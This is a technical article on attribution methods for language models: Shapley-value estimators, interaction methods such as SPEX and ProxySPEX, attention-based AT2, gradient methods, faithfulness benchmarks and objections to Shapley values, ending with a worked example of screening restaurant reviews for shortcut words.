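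In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, KernelSHAP scores had an R² of −3.94 on film reviews of 128 to 255 words. This negative result shows that Shapley values are poor predictors for half-masked reviews, but not that the estimates were far from the exact Shapley values, which nobody computed for these texts.

### Finding interactions in one prompt

A 500-word prompt has 124,750 pairs of words and about 20.7 million triples, so testing every combination is impractical. SPEX relies on the expectation that only a few combinations matter. It describes the value function as a sum of parity terms:

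$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

Here S is the set of visible words, and each term depends only on whether an even or odd number of the words in T are visible. If most of the coefficients F(T) are close to zero, the method can find the large ones without checking them all:

1. **Group the coefficients.** SPEX chooses the masks so that the outputs reveal sums of coefficients, with each coefficient falling into one of a few hundred groups. Since large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one.
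2. **Identify the words.** It then changes the masks in a planned way. Each change flips the sign of a coefficient if T contains an odd number of the changed words. The pattern of signs therefore encodes which words T contains.
3. **Decode the pattern.** Noise can flip some of the signs. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, of the kind that recovers damaged messages, to find the most plausible T.
4. **Subtract and repeat.** Removing a known coefficient from its groups can leave another one alone there, which the method can then decode.

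The number of evaluations grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. In the main experiments it was 31,488 for 93 to 215 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. The method therefore uses about eight times as many evaluations as SVS-25 for a 150-word text, but about the same number for 1,720 words. At these settings, it is not worth using on very short inputs. A 14-word input has only 16,384 subsets, so evaluating all of them would give exact Shapley values with fewer evaluations than the 21,504 the method uses.

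Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with the best additive explanations, testing each explanation on 10,000 new masks:

| Task and input length | Explained model | R², SPEX | R², best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | DistilBERT | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions on a paragraph, 128–255 words | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.43 |
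| Questions on a paragraph, 256–511 words | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The gain is as large as 0.24 in one row but only 0.04 in another. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX needed about 114 coefficients on average, fewer than one per word.

Interactions can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time when asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. KernelSHAP gave the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This would make sense if the model recognised the famous puzzle and gave the usual answer to it,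 but the interaction alone doesn't prove that.

#### From interactions back to Shapley values

Once the coefficients are known, the Shapley values need no further evaluations:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For three words that matter only together, $F(\{i\})$ and $F(\{1,2,3\})$ are both −w/8, and the formula gives a Shapley value of 2(w/8 + w/24) = w/3. The Banzhaf value is $-2F(\{i\})$, or w/4. Terms with an even number of words don't affect the Shapley values, and pairing each mask with its complement cancels exactly these terms.

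#### Learning the interactions with decision trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of evaluations by using another regularity, which is that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones that are also large. They checked this by removing one word at a time from each of the largest interactions. In more than 80% of cases, the remaining set was also among the largest. The test covered 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, with fairly small models, so it is limited evidence about large decoders.

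ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Draw random masks and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, to predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the trees' coefficients F(T) exactly, which requires no further model calls.
4. Keep the largest ones. About 200 were enough to match the full set.
5. Refit those coefficients to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions in cross-validation.

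Trees suit this pattern because they build a combination one word at a time, splitting first on a single word and then on a second word within one of the branches. The trees did poorly in simulations with large five-way interactions that contained no smaller ones.

Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for n inputs, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for 300 words. ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. Across four datasets, its predictions were on average 15% to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, an additive regression that sets most scores to zero. Running time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for an image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. For question answering, the paper's main text names 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but its appendix describes a 3-billion-parameter one, so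 the size of the largest model tested is unclear.

A high R² in these tests doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values. ProxySPEX shows each word with a probability of one half, so about 95% of the masks for a 300-word prompt show between 133 and 167 words. Shapley values give only about 12% of their weight to contexts of that size. The other 88% depends on the trees' predictions for smaller and larger contexts, including nearly empty and nearly complete prompts, which almost never appeared in training.

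Someone who wants Shapley values should therefore draw masks of all sizes and correct the trees' token scores with the regression-adjusted estimator. It would make sense to leave the trees' interaction estimates uncorrected, because the correction often worsened the scores for larger combinations in tests by Thies and colleagues.

#### Searching a long context

A user who wants only the few passages that mattered most doesn't need to score everything. *TracLLM* (2025) searches from coarse to fine by scoring large groups of text, keeping the highest-scoring groups, splitting them and scoring the parts. For example, a search through 1,024 sentences could start with 16 groups of 64, then keep the best eight in each round and cut each in half. By the seventh round, the groups are single sentences. With 25 orders per round, this takes about 2,800 evaluations, compared with 25,600 to score every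 sentence.

The search can discard a relevant passage early, because a group's score may be close to zero if one of its sentences supports the response and another opposes it. Leave-one-out scoring also makes two groups look unimportant when they contain the same fact, since removing either one changes nothing. Shapley values share the credit between the two groups, so they are safer for this kind of search. But the final scores apply only to the text the search kept, and they aren't Shapley values for the whole prompt.

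*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids masked evaluations by changing the value function. It compares the model's internal vector for a generated token with stored vectors for the tokens in the context, and treats the closest matches as a nearest-neighbour predictor. The exact Shapley values of this predictor follow from sorting the distances, which is fast even for long contexts. However, these values describe the nearest-neighbour predictor, and the language model may use the context differently.

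### Amortizing attribution for generative models

All of these methods start from scratch with every new prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) amortizes the work for decoders with up to 8 billion parameters. Its method, AT2, learns how useful each of the model's attention heads is for estimating the importance of earlier text. An attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each.

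A simple average of these weights over all heads is an unreliable guide to importance, because heads do different jobs. In one example, the model answered a question about the distances of a kicker's field goals. One head gave high weights to the three distances in the article, while others attended to apparently unrelated words. AT2 therefore learns a coefficient for each head. The score for a piece of text s is

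$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to s, summed over the tokens of s and averaged over the response tokens being explained. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the whole explainer consists of 1,024 numbers.

#### How AT2 learns the coefficients

AT2 builds on ContextCite, which fits a separate additive model to each prompt. ContextCite samples random masks that hide each piece of text with probability one half, and records the probability p of the original response under each mask. It then converts each p to log(p/(1 − p)), which is unbounded, and fits a LASSO regression to the results. Because LASSO assumes that only a few pieces matter, it can work with fewer masks than pieces.

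AT2 uses the same kind of data but fits one set of coefficients to many prompts:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's own responses.
2. For each prompt, hide a random half of the tokens 32 times and record the probability of the original response. AT2 hides a token by blocking all attention to it, so it needs no replacement text.
3. For each mask, add up the scores of the visible tokens.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the converted probabilities, prompt by prompt.

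This takes about 64,000 forward passes. The 5,000 SVS-25 labels for Yelp reviews took nearly 19 million evaluations of a much smaller model, assuming 150 tokens per review. AT2 needs less data because it has few coefficients to fit. It also uses information from the explained model's run on the prompt, whereas the BERT explainer has to infer the classifier's behaviour from the text alone.

AT2 learns scores that predict ablation effects (the changes in output when random halves of the text are removed), so the scores aren't estimates of Shapley values. An unrestricted additive model fit to such ablations gives Banzhaf values, which can differ greatly from Shapley values when words interact. If five words have a combined effect of w but no effect unless all are present, each has a Shapley value of w/5 but a Banzhaf value of w/16.

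The scale of the scores is also arbitrary. Doubling all the coefficients leaves every correlation unchanged, so it doesn't affect the training objective. The scores have no required total, so comparing their total with the change in output can't reveal errors. Because AT2 calculates the correlation separately for each prompt, a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in two prompts.

#### Accuracy and cost

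Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using summaries and answers based on documents. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where the task was to find the thoughts an answer depended on. They measured how far the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces, and the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects over random masks.

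The per-prompt surrogates served as a near-ideal standard, since they learn directly from the prompt they explain. AT2 performed about as well as surrogates that used many masks, and consistently better than average attention or a gradient method. It stayed accurate for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, so one training run may serve many uses of the same model. AT2 also worked well for sentences, although it was trained only on token scores.

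With AT2, explaining a new response took less than half the time of one forward pass, while surrogates needed at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore saves enough compute to offset its training after about 2,000 explanations when compared with surrogates that use 32 masks, and after about 250 when compared with surrogates that use 256.

| Method | What it estimates | Passes, 150 words | Passes, 500 words |
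|---|---|---|---|
| SVS-25 | Shapley values | 3,751 | 12,501 |
| SPEX | Interactions | 31,488 | 39,168 |
| ProxySPEX | Interactions | 2,200–8,700 | 9,000–35,900 |
| Per-prompt surrogate | Ablation effects | 32–256 | 32–256 |
| AT2, after training | Ablation effects | Less than half | Less than half |

The table counts one token per word and leaves out the original pass that produced the response. The number of passes the surrogate needs doesn't depend on length because the user chooses the number of masks, but 32 masks for 500 words can work only if very few words matter.

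Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. For questions that require two of several passages, they kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again. The answers improved more than they did with passages chosen by average attention or by a surrogate with 32 masks. This shows that the scores are useful for selecting passages, which is easier than ranking hundreds of tokens.

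AT2 has limits that more training can't remove. It needs access to the model's internals, so it can't explain a model available only through a commercial interface. Fast attention software often doesn't store the attention weights, so AT2 has to recompute them from saved intermediate results (the timing above includes this). Its scores are additive, so they miss interactions between pieces of text. Attention also helps produce the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" when explaining "cat".

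#### A Shapley version of AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 only on ablation effects, but adapting it to Shapley values would take few changes. The masks would have to follow KernelSHAP's probabilities, and the loss would have to be FastSHAP's squared error, with the scores constrained to sum to the correct total. AT2's scores are a weighted sum of known attention values, so ordinary linear regression would find the best coefficients, using the same 64,000 passes as 64,000 equations for 1,024 unknowns.

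This would extend amortized Shapley values well beyond the BERT classifiers that Yang and colleagues studied. It is not known how well attention weights can predict Shapley values, which depend heavily on what the model does with nearly empty prompts. A developer could test this against SVS-25 scores for a few hundred held-out prompts, using sentences as players to reduce computation. A prompt of 40 sentences takes 1,001 evaluations, so 200 prompts would take about 200,000, roughly three times as many as training AT2.

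## Choosing between amortized Shapley values and other attribution methods

An amortized explainer scores a text in one pass, which is far faster than sampling. But several other attribution methods also take only one or two passes, and they need no training. The choice depends on what access the user has to the model, what each score measures, and how well the scores predict the model's behaviour.

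### How the other methods compute a score

The "not good" classifier shows how the methods differ. It returns 0.5 when both words are masked, 0.4 when only "not" is visible, 0.9 when only "good" is visible, and 0.1 when both are visible.

#### Masking tokens

Leave-one-out, which masks one token of the full text at a time, gives −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good".

LIME runs the model on randomly masked copies of the text and fits an additive regression to the outputs, giving more weight to masks that hide few tokens. The regression's coefficients are the scores. If all four masks of "not good" had equal weight, the coefficients would be the Shapley values, −0.45 and +0.05. If the fully masked input had no weight, the regression would fit the other three outputs exactly, and its coefficients would be the leave-one-out scores. LIME's scores therefore depend on how fast the weights fall as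 the masks hide more tokens. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with weights that lead to the Shapley values for texts of any length.

#### Following gradients

Gradient methods work on the token embeddings. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token i and $x_i'$ a reference embedding, often all zeros. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients compute

$$s_i^{\text{IxG}}=(x_i-x_i')\cdot\nabla_{x_i}f(x),\qquad s_i^{\text{IG}}=(x_i-x_i')\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}f\Bigl(x'+\frac km(x-x')\Bigr).$$

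Input-times-gradient treats the slope of the output at the real input as constant all the way to the reference. Integrated gradients averages the slope at m points between the reference and the input.

Suppose each word in "not good" can fade in gradually, with strengths a and b that run from 0 (masked) to 1 (fully visible). One function that matches all four outputs is 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.7ab. Another is the same function with b² in place of b in the last term:

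| Method | "not", last term ab | "good", last term ab | "not", last term ab² | "good", last term ab² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Input-times-gradient | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Shapley values | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.33 | −0.07 |

Input-times-gradient matches leave-one-out and integrated gradients matches the Shapley values for the first function, but neither match holds for the second. Masking methods give both functions the same attributions, because they only use inputs in which each word is either present or masked, and the functions agree on those inputs. Gradient methods also depend on how the model responds to partly masked words, which no text contains.

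#### Attention and relevance propagation

The simplest attention methods take the attention weights from the model's last layer or average them over all layers. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to trace paths back to the input. All of these scores are zero or positive, so they can't show that a token such as "not" lowered the output. They also don't depend on which output the user wants to explain, unless a further step adds that information, as AT2 does with its learned coefficients.

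Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its main principle, conservation, which requires the relevance values in every layer to add up to the output score. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and receives inputs of 3 and 1, these inputs get 0.6 and 0.2.

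LRP treats activation functions differently from an ordinary gradient. The difference is large for activations that level off, such as tanh. At an input of 3, tanh outputs 0.995 but has a slope of only about 0.01, so input-times-gradient credits the input with about 0.03, while LRP passes back the full 0.995.

AttnLRP extends the rules to attention and normalization layers. In practice, it is input-times-gradient with modified slopes (*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, 2026), so it takes a single backward pass. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues adopt AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax step in attention and note that it is stable but doesn't conserve total relevance.

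### Access and cost

The table counts passes for a text of L tokens, including the pass on the original text:

| Method | Access needed | Forward passes | Backward passes | Random? | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | L + 1 | 0 | No | Choice of mask |
| LIME, m masks | Outputs | m + 1 | 0 | Yes | Choice of mask and weights |
| KS-m | Outputs | m + 2 | 0 | Yes | Choice of mask |
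| SVS-m | Outputs | mL + 1 | 0 | Yes | Choice of mask |
| Attention weights | Internals | 1 | 0 | No | None |
| Input-times-gradient | Gradients | 1 | 1 | No | Choice of reference |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | Gradients | m | m | No | Choice of reference |
| AttnLRP | Internals and gradients | 1 | 1 | No | A rule for each type of layer |
| Amortized explainer | Outputs, for training only | 1, of the explainer | 0 | No, once trained | Thousands of reference explanations, then training |

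A backward pass that stops at the embeddings takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, because it doesn't need gradients for the model's weights. Input-times-gradient therefore takes about two passes. An explainer as large as the explained model saves only one of them, so speed is a poor reason to train it when gradients are available. The case for training an explainer is better when the explained model is much larger than the explainer or returns only its outputs. An explainer may also approximate Shapley values more accurately than a gradient method, but Yang and colleagues compared theirs only with other Shapley estimators.

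Gradient methods can attribute the log-probability of a whole response with one backward pass, but attributing each token of a 100-token response separately takes 100 backward passes. Masking methods need no extra evaluations for this, because each evaluation gives the probabilities of all the response tokens.

### Testing faithfulness by removing tokens

Most faithfulness tests either remove the highest-ranked tokens, which should change the output a lot, or keep only those tokens, which should preserve it.

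Both tests produce unnatural text, which may itself cause part of the change in the model's output. Comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random tokens helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because removing "not" damages a sentence in a different way than removing "the" does.

The tests also favour methods based on the same kind of masking as the test. Leave-one-out scores have this advantage when a test removes single tokens. Input-times-gradient with a zero reference has it when a test sets embeddings to zero, because the method estimates the effect of that change. Repeating the test with a second kind of replacement, such as deletion, shows how much a method's rank depends on this advantage.

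Yang and colleagues masked up to 20% of the tokens and measured the classifier's accuracy. By this measure, their amortized explainer was more faithful than KS-200 but less faithful than KS-2000, KS-8000 and SVS-25. Every method used padding as the mask, and so did the test, so the choice of mask gave none of them an advantage. The test doesn't show how the explainer compares with a gradient method or leave-one-out.

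On Yelp, the result seems to conflict with the rank correlations, where the explainer beat KS-2000 by 0.61 to 0.51. The correlation covers the whole ranking, whereas the removal test depends only on which tokens are in the top fifth. As in the stability tests, KernelSHAP's errors probably lower its correlation more than they distort the top of the ranking. KS-2000 may therefore be better for finding the few most important words, although it takes far longer. Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when the predicted label does, so a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't affect it.

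### Comparisons on decoder models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in an existing faithfulness test for decoder-only models. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, between 0 and 1, and sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero. It then measures how much the next-token probabilities change. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, so it can do well without identifying the important tokens.

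On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while common gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores then got 0.132 in the retention test, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did better. It got 0.138 and kept 62 words.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power that gives them a chosen average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.36, so the test keeps fewer tokens but their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 averages between 0.05 and 0.95 and summarized the results as the area under the curve. They used three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. The table averages their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct,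 and higher is better in both columns:

| Method | Keeping high-scoring tokens | Removing high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Value Zeroing (blanks one token's internal vector at a time) | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The five attribution methods are almost tied in the retention test. In the removal test, attention and Value Zeroing do no better than random scores. Grad-ELLM leads that test, but for one of the two models its lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which removal scores reach 2.4, compared with less than 1 on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 for that model, slightly behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. On the short film-review sentences of SST-2,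 random scores do better in the removal test than every attribution method on one model, and better than all but Grad-ELLM on the other.

Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differently. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero, or those of all the other tokens, and recorded the probability of the correct next token. The table shows the difference between the area under the curve for keeping the top tokens and the area for removing them, so higher is better:

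| Method | Factual completions | Questions on a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input-times-gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation, Jantsch and colleagues' own method, passes a vector for the target token back through the network in one forward and one backward pass. On two of their three tasks, input-times-gradient is hardly better than random, while attention does well. Huang and Chan's removal test favours gradients over attention, but it depends on the size of the scores and the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Jantsch and colleagues use only the ranking of the scores and the probability of one token. Users should therefore choose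 a test that resembles their intended use before comparing methods.

*Noiser* (2025) reports faithfulness scores for ten attribution methods, including SHAP, a sampled Shapley method, on six decoders with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On the LongRA benchmark, SHAP averaged 1.95, behind integrated gradients (2.25), input-times-gradient (2.40) and occlusion (3.01), a form of leave-one-out. LIME and last-layer attention scored about 0.5. The paper's own method, which adds noise to the embeddings, scored 5.07. Eight of the ten methods have identical scores for the 2-billion and 9-billion Gemma models, so the scores for at least one of them probably contain an error. With both models excluded, SHAP averages 1.87 and still trails the same three methods. Too few samples could cause this result even if exact Shapley values would do well.

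None of these three comparisons includes an amortized Shapley explainer in its main results. The evidence for the faithfulness of such explainers therefore comes from BERT classifiers, and it is not known whether they would beat a gradient method on a decoder.

Agreement between methods can't replace such tests. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even when methods agree, they may all be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for a language model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. Agreement among the methods did not predict agreement with the measured effects. When the researchers inserted sentiment into a text, the methods located it well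 above chance, but they failed to locate deletions.

### Objections to Shapley values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) raises several objections that apply even to exact Shapley values, so more samples or a better explainer would not resolve them.

Redundant features can change Shapley values even when the output stays the same. Suppose a question A and a fact B together raise the output by 0.6, and neither has an effect alone. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.3. If the prompt states the fact twice, and either copy is enough, A's value rises to 0.4 and each copy of the fact gets 0.1. The two copies together now get 0.2 instead of 0.3. Kumar and colleagues derive this for value functions that fill in hidden features based on the visible ones, but the arithmetic is the same when hidden tokens are replaced with padding, provided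 either copy has the full effect.

If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, its expected output is zero unless every feature is known. Shapley values therefore assign each feature 1/d of the output, even if one feature is a hundred times larger than the others.

Masking also lets a dishonest developer hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier work on models that discriminate illegally on ordinary inputs but behave differently on the unusual inputs that KernelSHAP creates, which makes the scores look fair. An amortized explainer trained on those scores would learn to reproduce them.

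Kwon and Zou (2022) object to giving all marginal effects the same weight regardless of how many features are already visible. In *WeightedSHAP*, they identify simple settings in which this gives a less influential feature the larger score. Their method learns the weights from data, and on several real datasets the features it ranked highest reproduced the model's predictions better than those ranked highest by Shapley values. A developer can test this idea on text without new evaluations by storing each token's effect and position in every sampled order. But with 25 orders, weights that favour a few positions leave only a few effects to average, which makes the scores noisier.

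Logicians object that Shapley values can give nonzero scores to features that the prediction doesn't need. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains "prize" or "lottery", and a message contains only "prize". That word guarantees the flag, so the absence of "lottery" is irrelevant. If each word is equally likely to be present or absent when its value is unknown, "prize" scores +0.375 and the absence of "lottery" scores −0.125. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

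#### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove the most general result, which covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores satisfy efficiency, which here means they sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

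Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to small changes in that feature, such as "rises" and "falls". The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Here the two terms are the worst-case probabilities of choosing correctly when the first description is true and when the second is true. Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches the theorem's upper limit.

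When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Two models can both return 0.8 for the current input and average 0.5 over the baseline, so both receive a score of 0.3, even though the output can rise with the feature in one model and fall in the other.

The theorem has conditions:

- The feature must vary continuously around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the same proof works for discrete features with enough possible values.
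- Some baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can do this, but linear models can't.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores fail on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested how the methods perform in practice on eight tabular and image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at two tasks: deciding whether to increase or decrease a feature, and detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing. In theory, plain gradients always detect sensitivity to small enough changes.

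The same ambiguity affects masked text. Consider an additive classifier that returns 0.5 with both words masked, 0.05 for "not", 0.55 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Its Shapley values are −0.45 and +0.05, the same as the original classifier's. But masking "good" lowers this classifier's output from 0.1 to 0.05, while it raises the original's from 0.1 to 0.4. The Shapley values alone therefore don't determine the effect of masking "good".

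*The Attribution Impossibility* describes a different limit, which applies to any feature ranking. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can stay the same across both models and be faithful to each. This matters for conclusions about a whole family of retrained models, but not for explaining one fixed model.

### Replies to the objections

Many of the objections concern questions that Shapley values don't answer. In the filter example, −0.125 is correct as an average effect, because the absence of "lottery" makes a flag less likely when nobody knows whether "prize" is present. A user who wants to know what guarantees the flag needs a different method. In the redundant fact example, an analyst who notices the repetition can treat both copies as one player, so that the question and the fact score 0.3 each again.

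Chen and Guo defend Shapley values with a fixed baseline for financial text. They propose properties that an explanation should have if the model follows common financial knowledge, and prove that these Shapley values have them. One property, a form of monotonicity, is that a word's score can't be negative if replacing the baseline wording with that word never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text is. Shapley values have this property because they average the effects of that replacement, none of which is negative. In the paper's FinBERT example, "strong" should always raise sentiment compared with leaving it out, and it scores 0.95.

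One argument against using integrated gradients for token attribution is that text isn't continuous. Words can be turned into vectors, but the path between two vectors may not preserve the relationship between the words. The table for "not good" supports this concern, since the integrated gradients scores changed even though the outputs for all four possible texts stayed the same.

This defence is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Chen and Guo infer the sign of the score from known model behaviour, whereas the theorem is about inferring behaviour from the score. A positive score doesn't prove that a word always raises the output. "Good" scores +0.05 but lowers the output when "not" is visible. An analyst can check for this by looking at the individual marginal effects from permutation sampling instead of only their average.

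Permutation sampling keeps the monotonicity guarantee for any number of orders, because every effect it averages is zero or positive. An amortized explainer can violate monotonicity, because a prediction error can turn a small positive score negative. Its scores also aren't exactly complete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. This is no advantage, because the explainer is trained to reproduce scores to which the theorem does apply.

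In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead learn an ordering of a model's internal components by directly minimizing a loss that the user chooses. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method because only the order of the scores matters, not their total. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task precisely, then querying the model about it many times. Amortization is compatible with this advice. If users need to predict the effects of removing text, a developer can train the explainer on those effects instead of Shapley values.

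### A decision rule

1. **Start with the question.** To learn what a specific edit does, make the edit and compare the two outputs. To rank the effects of removing single tokens, use leave-one-out. Use Shapley values when the aim is to divide the difference between the output and a stated baseline among the tokens, including the effects of their combinations. To find the passages that support a generated answer, test attention-based methods such as AT2 first, and use SPEX or ProxySPEX if the combinations themselves matter.

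2. **Count the inputs.** For up to a few thousand texts, compute Shapley values directly by sampling. Training an explainer saves computation only for much larger numbers, about 42,000 Yelp reviews when compared with sampling of equal accuracy. A need for immediate answers can justify it sooner.

3. **If gradients are available, test them before training anything.** Compute SVS-25 scores for a few hundred texts, which the developer would need anyway to check an explainer. Compare them with integrated gradients, AttnLRP and input-times-gradient. If one of these is accurate enough, it needs no training labels. If the model returns only its outputs, the choice is between masking methods and an amortized explainer.

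4. **Set the tolerance for error.** The published explainers' rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.42 may be enough to sort through thousands of predictions for ones that deserve a closer look. If a decision about a person depends on which word ranks first, use sampling with enough orders to separate the leading words, and confirm the result by editing the text.

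## Diagnosing model behaviour across many inputs

Each explanation covers one output. To find out whether a classifier regularly relies on a shortcut, such as treating an actor's name as evidence that a film is good, an analyst has to compare attribution scores across thousands of inputs and then test the suspected shortcut on the classifier itself.

### From a suspicion to a test

1. **State the behaviour precisely.** A test can refute "the classifier uses neutral words as evidence of sentiment", but not "the classifier is biased".
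2. **Score many inputs for the same class.** Scores for the predicted class are hard to combine. A word that always makes a positive label less likely scores below zero in reviews classified as positive and above zero in the others, so its average can be close to zero.
3. **Aggregate by word or category.** Average each word's score over the texts that contain it. Categories such as names or dates combine the evidence on words that are too rare to judge individually.
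4. **Edit the flagged words and rerun the classifier.** Replace each word with one that should make no difference, and compare the result with that of an equally small edit elsewhere in the text.

Analysts sometimes call tokens shortcuts without checking whether those tokens should influence the label. *DBR* (2025), for example, treats the tokens with the highest integrated gradients scores as shortcuts. In a positive film review, this could flag "superb", which should influence the label.

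Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, automated the editing. A language model weakens or removes the highest-scoring word, or inserts a distracting one. A second model checks that the original and the edited text each imply the other, and a fluency check rejects unnatural wording. A changed prediction counts as a verified failure only if the edit passes both checks. On three datasets and four small models, this produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as heuristic edits and exposed the models' excessive reliance on names and formatting. Part of the gain may come from better-written edits rather than from the attributions.

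The checks also need to be verified. One of Chen and Besenk's illustrative edits turns "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a sentiment classifier that changes its label after this edit may well be right.

If the suspicion already names a word, the analyst can edit that word straight away. Attribution helps when nobody knows which words to test.

### Screening 100,000 reviews

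Suppose a company suspects that its classifier reacts to neutral words but doesn't know which ones. It has 100,000 new restaurant reviews of 150 tokens each, and an amortized explainer that scores tokens for the positive class.

The explainer scores all the reviews in 1.4 hours. The word "voucher" stands out, with an average score of −0.05 across the 2,000 reviews (2%) that contain it, although vouchers have nothing to do with food quality. The analyst computes SVS-25 scores for those 2,000 reviews and gets an average of −0.04. Some drop in size is normal, because screening thousands of words tends to pick out words whose averages are too extreme by chance.

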